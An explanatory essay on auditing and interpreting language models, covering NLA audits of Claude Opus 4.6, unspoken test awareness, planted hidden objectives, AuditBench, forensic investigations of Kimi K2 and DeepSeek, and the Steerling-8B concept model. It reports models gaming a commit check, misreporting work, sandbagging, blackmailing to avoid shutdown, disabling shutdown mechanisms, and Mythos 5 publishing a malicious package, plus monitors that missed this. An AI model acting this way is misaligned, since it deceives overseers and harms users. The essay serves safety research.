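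The verbalizer begins by imitating the prepared summaries, which are one model's guesses about another model's thoughts, made from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about training a model to imitate human explanations partly applies here, although the later training ties the words to the activation.

### Invented details and a rhyme about a mouse

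NLA explanations contain many false statements. One explanation for a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean history, named a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training.

Explanations are right about general themes more often than about names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the pattern is too noisy to judge a single claim. All of this evidence comes from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. An auditor mostly wants to know about the model's suspicions and plans, and she has no text to check those claims against.

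One way to test such a claim is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The couplet's first line ends with "grab it", and at the end of that line the NLA described a plan to finish the next one with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two estimates. They then added it to the model's real activation:

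h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most completions ended in "mouse" or "house". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

A steering vector made from the word "mouse" might make that word more likely whether or not the model had planned anything. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered with an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's explanations. When they steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, it gave odd numbers more often. A random vector of the same kind had less effect. Since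 the edit did not add a request for odd numbers, this is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs on Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka doesn't seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

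The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. In five conversations that each switched into a different language, references to that language appeared long before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. So the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

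This is probably the most convincing use of an NLA so far, since few people would have thought to ask the model whether it took an English speaker for a Russian. The explanations did not have to be accurate in detail, because they only supplied a hypothesis, which the training data then confirmed.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces how internal features influence the output supported this account. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to mislead. That reading is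 reasonable, though someone who suspected the model of scheming could have cited the same explanations as evidence.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer intends to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never wrote that the situation might be artificial. But the NLA's explanation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

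To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and had another model grade the explanations. They counted a conversation as showing test awareness if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. The rates below come from their paper and from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers.

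| Type of conversation | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Conversations on claude.ai, from users who had opted in | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. The 4% is two sessions out of 50, both about designing evaluations.

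The same rule produced all the figures, so the difference between tests and real use is informative, but the percentages themselves are less so. If references to testing were scattered at random, sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised the 16% to about 29%. The grader also counted an explanation that called a task consistent with the SWE-bench format, though a model could recognise a famous benchmark without believing that anyone was watching.

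Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural, signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them. When they steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, the measure rose or fell accordingly. These results support using NLAs to compare one test with another, but they do not show that a rate of 20% means that, a fifth of the time, the model believes it is being tested.

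The blackmail test also shows that low figures can be unreliable, because the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. A sample of 50 tokens can easily miss the relevant passage in a response thousands of tokens long, and even tokens right next to the written suspicion produced explanations that did not mention it.

### Auditing agents and the planted objective

The human teams could play the 2025 game only once, because afterwards they knew the answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore built AI agents to take their place. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and training-data search found the planted objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

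The SAE in that experiment helped only if its training data included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents. A company auditing a real model might have no single set of incriminating documents to find, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an SAE and an NLA on generic text and gave them to a newer agent.

Without access to the model's training data, agents with the NLA found the planted objective 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe. The agent then read the NLA's explanations across the reply and found the behaviour described as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to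 recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

Several details make the result less general. The verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so its text might have come partly from what it had already learned from the invented documents and not from the activation it was describing. This hardly matters for an audit, since either source reveals what the model has learned, but it weakens the text as an explanation of one particular reply. The result also depended on the layer, since text from an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The researchers had also adjusted the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the older rules undervalued it.

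When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, including the invented ones, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help. Auditors who have the right data and know where to look may not need to read activations.

### Useful tools that agents fail to use

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 different tools, ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, and let it submit ten guesses per run. These are some of the results:

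| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text, with a second model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing as the user, with a second model writing prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and forcing the first words of a reply, with a second model writing prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

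The best tools needed no access to activations, but they did need control over the format in which text reaches the model, which ordinary chat doesn't provide. Their success is therefore consistent with the 2025 audit, where the team limited to prompts and replies failed. The tools worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and helped little with those that had learned it from example conversations and then received the strongest training against confessing.

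SAEs brought little benefit overall. In one favourable case, a model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because features about regulation and government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the best prompting tools reached 15 in 16 on the same model.

Agents often failed even with tools that produced useful evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could have the model continue raw text but had to write their own prompts, they never used the tool. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating them. Agents also misread good evidence. On a model that cheated at programming by hard-coding the answers to the test cases, an SAE feature pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles.

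A more capable agent might close part of this gap, and *AuditBench* did not include NLAs. Its models may also be unusually easy to audit, because training on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a clear trace in the activations. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training could be more diffuse.

### How much a clean audit proves

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that interpretability probably won't provide reliable safeguards against a deceptive AI, though he once thought it was the only realistic way to get them. Behavioural tests are unreliable because an advanced system could behave perfectly under observation, but he thinks people hold interpretability to a lower standard. Its tools are also error-prone, and an investigator who finds no sign of deception can't know whether she missed it. He still wants developers to use these tools alongside others,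 because their errors are likely to differ from those of behavioural tests. He is less sure what would happen if AI systems did vast amounts of interpretability research.

The agents' success rates illustrate his point about negative results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit finds it in 15% of the cases where it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6%. An audit that succeeds 42% of the time would lower it to 6.1%. A positive finding would be far more informative, particularly if the auditors then confirmed it in the training data.

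Other blind audits have had mixed results. In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, investigators looking for models that deliberately underperform classified only one model in five correctly, and two in five once they could retrain them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a human working with an agent correctly classified all five models from their behaviour alone, but the saboteurs had not learned to hide.

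The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* describes a later method that picks out words the model is reasoning with but has not written. Incidents with more recent models also show what audits can miss. Later in 2026, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

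Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's first report largely accepted this as the model's belief, but the company later decided that it should not have. The strongest evidence against accepting it came from re-running the model on edited transcripts, where making the surroundings look more real barely changed its behaviour until they were unambiguously real. Interpretability only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements might not match its internal state. Audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

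## Kimi K2: investigating why a model ignored an instruction

When Anthropic investigated the Mythos 5 incident, it already had a record of what the model did and wanted to find out why. Researchers in model forensics practise on smaller incidents. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* examines one in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was working on a routine programming task.

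### The blocked commit

The researchers told Kimi to improve type checking in a code library. A type checker is a program that looks for mismatches, such as text passed to a function that expects a number. Kimi had to add a script that runs the checker whenever somebody commits a change (records it in the project's history), and then commit a small marker file. The library already contained many type errors, so the new script blocked Kimi's own commit. The instructions required Kimi to fix every error before committing, but in 13% of runs it found a workaround instead.

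*Why do models task game*, a follow-up on newer models, reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro left errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs of a similar task with 258 type errors. In those runs, it typically wrote a script that checked only the Python files in the current commit. The marker file contains no Python, so the check passed.

How much a developer should worry depends on why the model ignored the instruction. The researchers call unwitting harm a mistake, and reserve "misalignment" for harm by a system that knew it was violating the user's intent. If a model deletes its monitoring code out of confusion, a filter that asks the user to approve deletions may be enough, but a model trying to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

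Words like "knew" need some care here. The researchers define a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. They admit that even this definition may not fit a network in which one circuit causes an action while another represents disapproval of it.

### Testing the hypotheses

In *Model Incrimination*, investigators first read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) to collect hypotheses. They then test each hypothesis's predictions by changing the prompt or the environment.

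Kimi's reasoning often contained remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". It also contained claims that Kimi's approach was more proper than the user's. So Kimi might have been avoiding effort or honestly misjudged what the user wanted.

If Kimi K2 was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there is less work to avoid. When the researchers reduced the number of type errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly. This fits laziness, but it also fits a model that can't repair so many errors, or one that avoids making many edits because they might break working code.

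Next, the researchers asked Kimi about the same situation as if somebody else had to decide. A model that sincerely believed the errors should stay would sometimes recommend leaving them, but Kimi never did. This makes it less likely that Kimi honestly misjudged what to do or was afraid of breaking things. It is weaker evidence against inability, since a model could recommend a long repair it couldn't do itself. However, Kimi's remarks about the amount of work suggest laziness rather than inability.

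The researchers then looked for signs that Kimi knew the developer would disapprove. They let it choose the scope of a review of its work. Only a broad review would catch the workaround, so a model trying to hide it should choose a narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing all the errors. They never saw this pattern.

They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and added that they could easily be wrong. Their doubt seems justified, because the review test measures concealment, and people who knowingly cut corners don't always hide it. The third-person answers are another reason for doubt. Kimi could state the right course when the job was somebody else's, which at least hints that it knew what the user wanted. Its rationalisations may have persuaded it otherwise by the time it acted, and it is unclear from the definition of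 misalignment whether that counts as knowing.

The follow-up researchers found evidence closer to incriminating when they tested DeepSeek v4 Pro on its version of the task. They told it that a grader would check whether its script covered every Python file, and varied who the grader was. Naming a simple pattern-matching program as the grader reduced the cheating less than naming a senior engineer did. When told that the program would grade it, DeepSeek often wrote a script that checked every file, but only if the commit included a Python file. Its reasoning often included the guess that the program would look only for a particular command.

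### Six practice cases

*Model Incrimination* uses six simulated environments in which models do something that looks alarming. An earlier write-up by Aditya and Gerson, two of the project's researchers, covers models that blew the whistle, deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation, cheated by taking shortcuts, or deliberately underperformed.

In the whistleblowing case, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's documents, it found a legal review revealing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. Kimi often added a warning to the email. The researchers edited the documents and the prompt to see which details mattered.

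| Change | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance details replaced with mundane content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several suspected motives removed together | about 3% |

Ethical concern therefore seems to be the largest single influence, though far from the only one. When the researchers kept the content and changed the recipient, the share of runs with a warning ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords. It was only 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator, which is odd if the aim was to stop the surveillance. The recipient's financial stake in the company explained the pattern better.

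In another environment, DeepSeek R1 deceived because it was trying to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into its history. The paper also reports that frontier models cheat strategically for reward, while weaker models do not. None of the six cases has a known right answer, so the researchers rely on agreement between independent experiments.

### Alarming behaviour with ordinary causes

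*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators found a more benign explanation. In the best-known, models blackmail someone to avoid deletion. The prompt included an instruction to analyse the model's situation and its implications for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Another group found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate.

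"Benign" is generous for a model that still commits blackmail in almost one run in five. The fall is also ambiguous, for a reason that Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, set out as an identity:

share of runs with the harmful act = share that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A blackmail rate of 18% could mean that 90% of runs reach a decision and 20% of those choose blackmail, or that 20% reach a decision and 90% of those choose blackmail. In separate simulated environments, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to discover the dilemma for itself, low rates were mostly due to runs that never reached a decision. The deleted instruction had told Claude to think about its predicament, so without it Claude may simply have faced the choice less often.

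Other cases are easier to explain. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, despite instructions to allow shutdown. They stopped once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, often through "overeagerness" to play a role or reach a goal. Making the settings more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring sabotage close to zero. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that the rate rose to as much as 8% when an auditor actively tried to provoke misbehaviour.

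Some of the benign explanations are disputed. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading documents about what would happen if it scored too well. The researchers found that it often took the documents as an instruction to underperform. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that*, a critic objected that confusion did not fully explain the same behaviour in OpenAI's o3. The researchers replied that their main results against a self-preservation motive also held for o3, but they were less confident because they could not see its full reasoning. They also regretted wording their conclusion so strongly.

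### What the method needs from a model

In the Kimi tests, the investigators edited text and files, ran the model again and counted the results, much as a lender can test a counterfactual by resubmitting an application. They didn't need the model's weights or a special architecture. This suits model freedom well, since they can use the same procedure on next year's model.

Investigating behaviour by editing prompts is also becoming cheap. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests 5 to 15 prompt edits to explain each case, for about $1–2 in total. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied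 on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

In the same study, other agents had to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Tools for reading activations did not improve their predictions. But editing the prompt can settle those questions, and there may be no clean edit for testing a suspicion that the model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so.

Editing prompts also gives little evidence about where in training a behaviour came from. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) compares a developer, who can trace harmful behaviour to poisoned training examples, with a regulator who has no access to the model. The regulator can show that the harm is systematic, but cannot tell whether it comes from a fault in the model or in the data someone gave it.

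### Many motives for one act

It is hard to tell why a model did something from its behaviour alone, because different motivations can produce the same behaviour. The researchers say these may include motivations that would not occur to a person. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 once invented search results after receiving fake ones that defamed Anthropic. The model turned out to be treating the fake results as an attack, which it had been trained to ignore, although its behaviour looked like deception.

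The researchers derive a specific prediction from each motive and combine tests that don't share a weakness. This helps, but the edits can still mislead. One edit may change two things at once, or leave part of the suspected cause in place. One cause can also mask the effect of another. In the whistleblowing case, changing Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, so anyone who tested only the country would have dismissed it. After the researchers had removed several stronger motives, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%.

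### When a test finds nothing

The researchers acknowledge that Kimi might have recognised the choice of review scope as a test, been confused by the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up. They advise changing one's mind very little when a predicted sign fails to appear, unless there is good reason to think the test would have revealed it. One remedy they propose is to build two models that commit the same bad act, one deliberately and one by mistake, and see whether an investigation can tell them apart.

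Aditya and Gerson also distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts to it. Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of whistleblowing runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the rest. This is reassuring only about awareness that the model writes down, and Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 suggests that a model can be aware of a test without writing it down. Test awareness may also be growing. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the later Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation setup in about 61% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%.

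The investigation also depends on being able to repeat the incident. The developer has to monitor its agents, with few enough false alarms that investigators can keep up, and save the full message history and a copy of the files. These records may not be enough if the agent was using live outside services. The researchers suggest that a language model could simulate the services' replies, which would make a rerun possible but might make it look less real to the agent.

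### Written reasoning that misleads or disappears

The method starts from the model's written reasoning, which may not be faithful. In the whistleblowing case, Kimi cited many motives at once. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, but ethics was not the motive Kimi cited most often. Some reasoning contains no clue. *Why do models task game* found that when newer models misreport their work, the reasoning before the false report is often no more than a remark about summarising what they have done.

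Researchers can test whether a sentence in a model's reasoning matters by having the model continue from that point many times, with and without the sentence. In one programming test, DeepSeek v4 Pro would decide to be honest and then write something like "Wait, I just want to pass." Keeping such sentences raised the cheating rate by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero, so they were at most a small part of the cause.

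The researchers reply that they never treat the reasoning as proof. They use it to form hypotheses, then run experiments to decide between them. This is a good answer to the problem of unfaithful reasoning as long as the true motive appears somewhere in the text or the investigator thinks of it.

This approach won't work if the written reasoning disappears. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind warns that changes to training could accidentally make written reasoning uninformative, and expects the field to move eventually to models that reason in vectors instead of words. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not replace the text, because investigators need the text to learn which questions to ask. They might instead get ideas from activations or from another model. Karvonen and colleagues point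 out that Claude Opus, given only a description of the behaviour, could guess the causes that Anthropic's activation-reading tool had found in its published cases, including the unexpected replies in Russian.

Developers who want to use model forensics can therefore choose any architecture, as long as the model still reasons in words that people can read and training doesn't teach it to write misleading ones.

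## Steerling-8B: a language model built around named concepts

The people who investigated Claude and Kimi had to work out which ideas a finished model was using. Developers of a concept bottleneck model choose the ideas before training. Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. A first network g turns the input x into scores for concepts that people have named, and a second function f predicts the answer from those scores alone:

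ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. If f is a weighted sum, a radiologist can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction. If the network's score for bone spurs is wrong, she can correct it and get a new prediction. But somebody has to label the training images with concepts as well as answers.

Koh and colleagues reported that their models graded knee X-rays and identified birds about as accurately as ordinary networks. But Gao and colleagues note that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy, because it can discard information that the task needs but the list of concepts doesn't cover.

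A concept's score can also carry information unrelated to its name, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose severe arthritis is more common at one of the hospitals that supplied the X-rays. The first network might give bone spurs a score of 0.91 at that hospital and 0.89 elsewhere. Both scores mean "bone spur" to the radiologist, but the second function can learn to use the difference to identify the hospital. Training encourages this whenever the hidden information improves predictions.

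One remedy is to train the second function on the true labels, which are always 0 or 1 and so have no decimals that could carry extra information. But the function is then not trained on the first network's imperfect scores, which it receives when the model is in use.

### How Steerling-8B works

The company Guide Labs applied this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and described the model in the August 2026 paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Julius Adebayo, who had led the earlier tests of saliency maps, supervised the project.

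Guide Labs first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an existing language model tag each one. This produced 14 million different tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. They then trained a smaller model to apply the labels to 11 billion passages.

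Most of the labels describe subject matter. About 80 describe tone and only 8 concern alignment, so the list would be of limited help to an auditor looking for a hidden motive.

In an ordinary language model, the final activation h goes straight to the output layer. That layer has a vector W_y for each possible token y and computes the token's score as h · W_y. Steerling-8B has an extra layer that first splits h into three parts:

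h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is a list of 4,096 numbers that gives the direction of a named concept, and kᵢ measures how active that concept is, from 0 to 1. Uⱼ and uⱼ have the same roles for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which training can use for any recurring pattern. The residual ε is whatever remains. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones.

Because the output layer is linear, the score splits the same way:

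score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the model is completing "The nurse gave him his daily dose of", and only two words are possible. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Contribution | "insulin" | "aspirin" |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes care (activity 0.9) | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × −1.0 = −0.9 |
| Pain relief (activity 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.8 | 0.9 |
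| Residual | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total score | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Probability | 92% | 8% |

Removing only "diabetes care" changes the scores to 1.4 and 2.5 and lowers the probability of "insulin" to 25%. You can calculate this exactly from the table, without running the model again.

The removal also raised the score of "aspirin", which the concept had been lowering. Guide Labs had the same problem when it subtracted a concept about publishing and unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. Its suppression tool therefore lowers the scores of only the words that a concept favours. In the example, "aspirin" would stay at 1.6 and "insulin" would fall to 45%. The tool also pushes earlier activations away from the concept, and the effect of that cannot be predicted from the table.

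### What the training adds

The split is informative only if the residual is small and the names are right, and both depend on training. The exact sum doesn't guarantee either, because the contributions would still add up if someone chose 160 random directions in an ordinary model's final activation and called everything they miss the residual.

Guide Labs trained the model to predict text and to activate the labelled concepts. It also trained the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones missed, and penalized overlap between the two groups. It randomly deleted part of the residual, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, to keep predictions from depending too heavily on it.

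To limit leakage, the researchers at first replaced the model's concept scores with the true labels. They gradually did this less often, and by the end of the second stage of training the model used only its own scores. This prepared it for real use, where nobody supplies labels, but it also removed the labels' protection against leakage.

The labels apply to whole passages, usually of about 150 tokens. Training treats the activity of a concept at each token as a probability and combines them:

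P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Activities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 93%. One strongly active token is enough to produce a high percentage, so the model learns from these labels that a passage concerns diabetes but not which words express it.

Steerling-8B also differs from most language models in being a diffusion model, trained to restore randomly masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. Guide Labs chose this method partly because it trains the model on text with missing words. An investigator can therefore mask "daily" in the sentence about the nurse and measure how the score of "insulin" changes. An ordinary language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, has no such mask.

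### The case against recovering structure afterwards

Rudin objected that a surrogate must misdescribe the model it imitates. Guide Labs objects more generally that ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting well, not for keeping concepts separate, responding sensibly when part of the input is missing, or writing down the reasons behind its answers. Post-hoc methods assume that some structure of this kind exists and try to recover it, but even a better method won't find structure that training never created.

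Guide Labs then defines a faithful explanation by two conditions. The first is agreement. Someone uses the explanation to predict how a change to the input or the activations will affect a score, then makes the change and compares:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error they will tolerate. The second condition is validity, which requires training to have prepared the model for that kind of change. Otherwise, the result may only show how the model reacts to something strange.

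| Method | What it measures | Condition it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether a classifier can read a concept from the activations | Agreement |
| Gradient | The effect of a tiny change | Agreement |
| Perturbation, as in SHAP | The effect of replacing a feature with a stand-in | Validity |

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's activations. If a probe can tell whether a text is about diabetes, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a small lending network has two activations, one for income and one for postcode, and its output is 3 × income + 0 × postcode. A probe can recover the postcode perfectly, but erasing the postcode doesn't change the output. Guide Labs cites studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations.

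Gradients fail when a large change has a different effect from a tiny one, as with the bright pixel in the earlier example. Perturbation methods make a large change, but they may replace a word with a blank or a row of zeros that never appeared in training.

### Information that is present but unused

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers in a medical task use the information in its activations. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, 400 descriptions of patients, of whom 144 needed urgent attention. The model identified only 65 of these (45%) in its answers, but a probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

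Basu and colleagues calculate a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour by subtracting the share of urgent cases found from an AUC, which is a different measure. The probe may also have relied partly on who wrote each case. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient encounters. A classifier that only recognised who had written a case would reach an AUC of 0.83. The probe did much better, so it probably used some medical information too, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

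The researchers also tried to correct Qwen's answers by pushing its activations towards those seen when it had caught a hazard. The strongest push corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. So changing the activations can affect the answers, though far less than one might expect from the probe's accuracy.

### A missing guarantee

Guide Labs accepts that each post-hoc explanation method can succeed in principle. The structural argument is only that ordinary training does not guarantee success.

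Useful structure can also appear without a direct reward. In Guide Labs' own models, the words that a concept's direction favoured became more closely related to the concept's name as the researchers used more computing power, although no part of the main training directly rewarded this. Anthropic did not design Claude Opus 4.6 around named concepts, but researchers used descriptions of its activations to find the faulty training examples behind its replies in Russian.

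Investigators can test agreement on a finished model, as a lender does when it checks a counterfactual. Validity isn't a problem in the lender's case, because an application with lower repayments is an ordinary application. The edited prompts in the Kimi investigation were also ordinary text. The objection about validity is stronger against greyed-out patches of a photograph or activations that no real input would produce.

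The missing mask is partly fixable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites earlier work that made masking valid by fine-tuning a model on masked text. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the explanation is no longer strictly post hoc, but developers can still choose almost any architecture.

How much a guarantee matters depends on how the explanations are used. A bank has to explain every refusal, including those nobody has investigated, so it would benefit from knowing in advance that its explanations will be reliable. An engineer looking for a fault can work with unreliable clues if she can check them.

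Steerling-8B doesn't always meet the two conditions either. Its standard explanation of which input words mattered uses Integrated Gradients along a path from the mask's embedding to the word's. Training included only the two ends of this path, never a token halfway between a mask and "daily", although Guide Labs describes it as a path of states that the model was trained on. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers Integrated Gradients. Masking each word, running the model again and measuring the change would avoid both problems.

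A fixed list of concepts gives equally accurate models a common vocabulary for their explanations, but the contribution of "diabetes care" could still differ between two training runs.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure the price, Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept layer, in both the ordinary left-to-right design and the diffusion design. The models had from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the concept layer. For each computing budget, the researchers found the model size with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then fitted a curve of the form

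lowest loss = a × C^α

where C is the amount of computation.

| Design | α without concepts | α with concepts | Loss reduction from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

Guide Labs describes the result as a small, fixed offset in how the models scale, not a penalty that grows. The curves are steeper for models with concepts, but the researchers don't claim that these models improve faster. They think the list of concepts held back the smallest models and so exaggerated the slope. The concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, compared with about 4% at 8 billion parameters.

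The experiments are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow rapidly, but they don't measure it at 8 billion parameters, because Guide Labs did not train a Steerling-8B without concepts. In its abstract, Guide Labs refers to three orders of magnitude of computation, but the computing budgets for the matched comparisons span a factor of only about 50. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much as the largest of them. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

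The comparison also leaves out the drawbacks of diffusion, which Guide Labs adopted partly for the sake of explanations. The unfamiliar method caused problems in training. Late in the first stage, the schedule hid most of the text, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. The second stage, which used a gentler schedule and more mathematics and code, more than made up the loss.

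Guide Labs compared the result with other open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Base model | Tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
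| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

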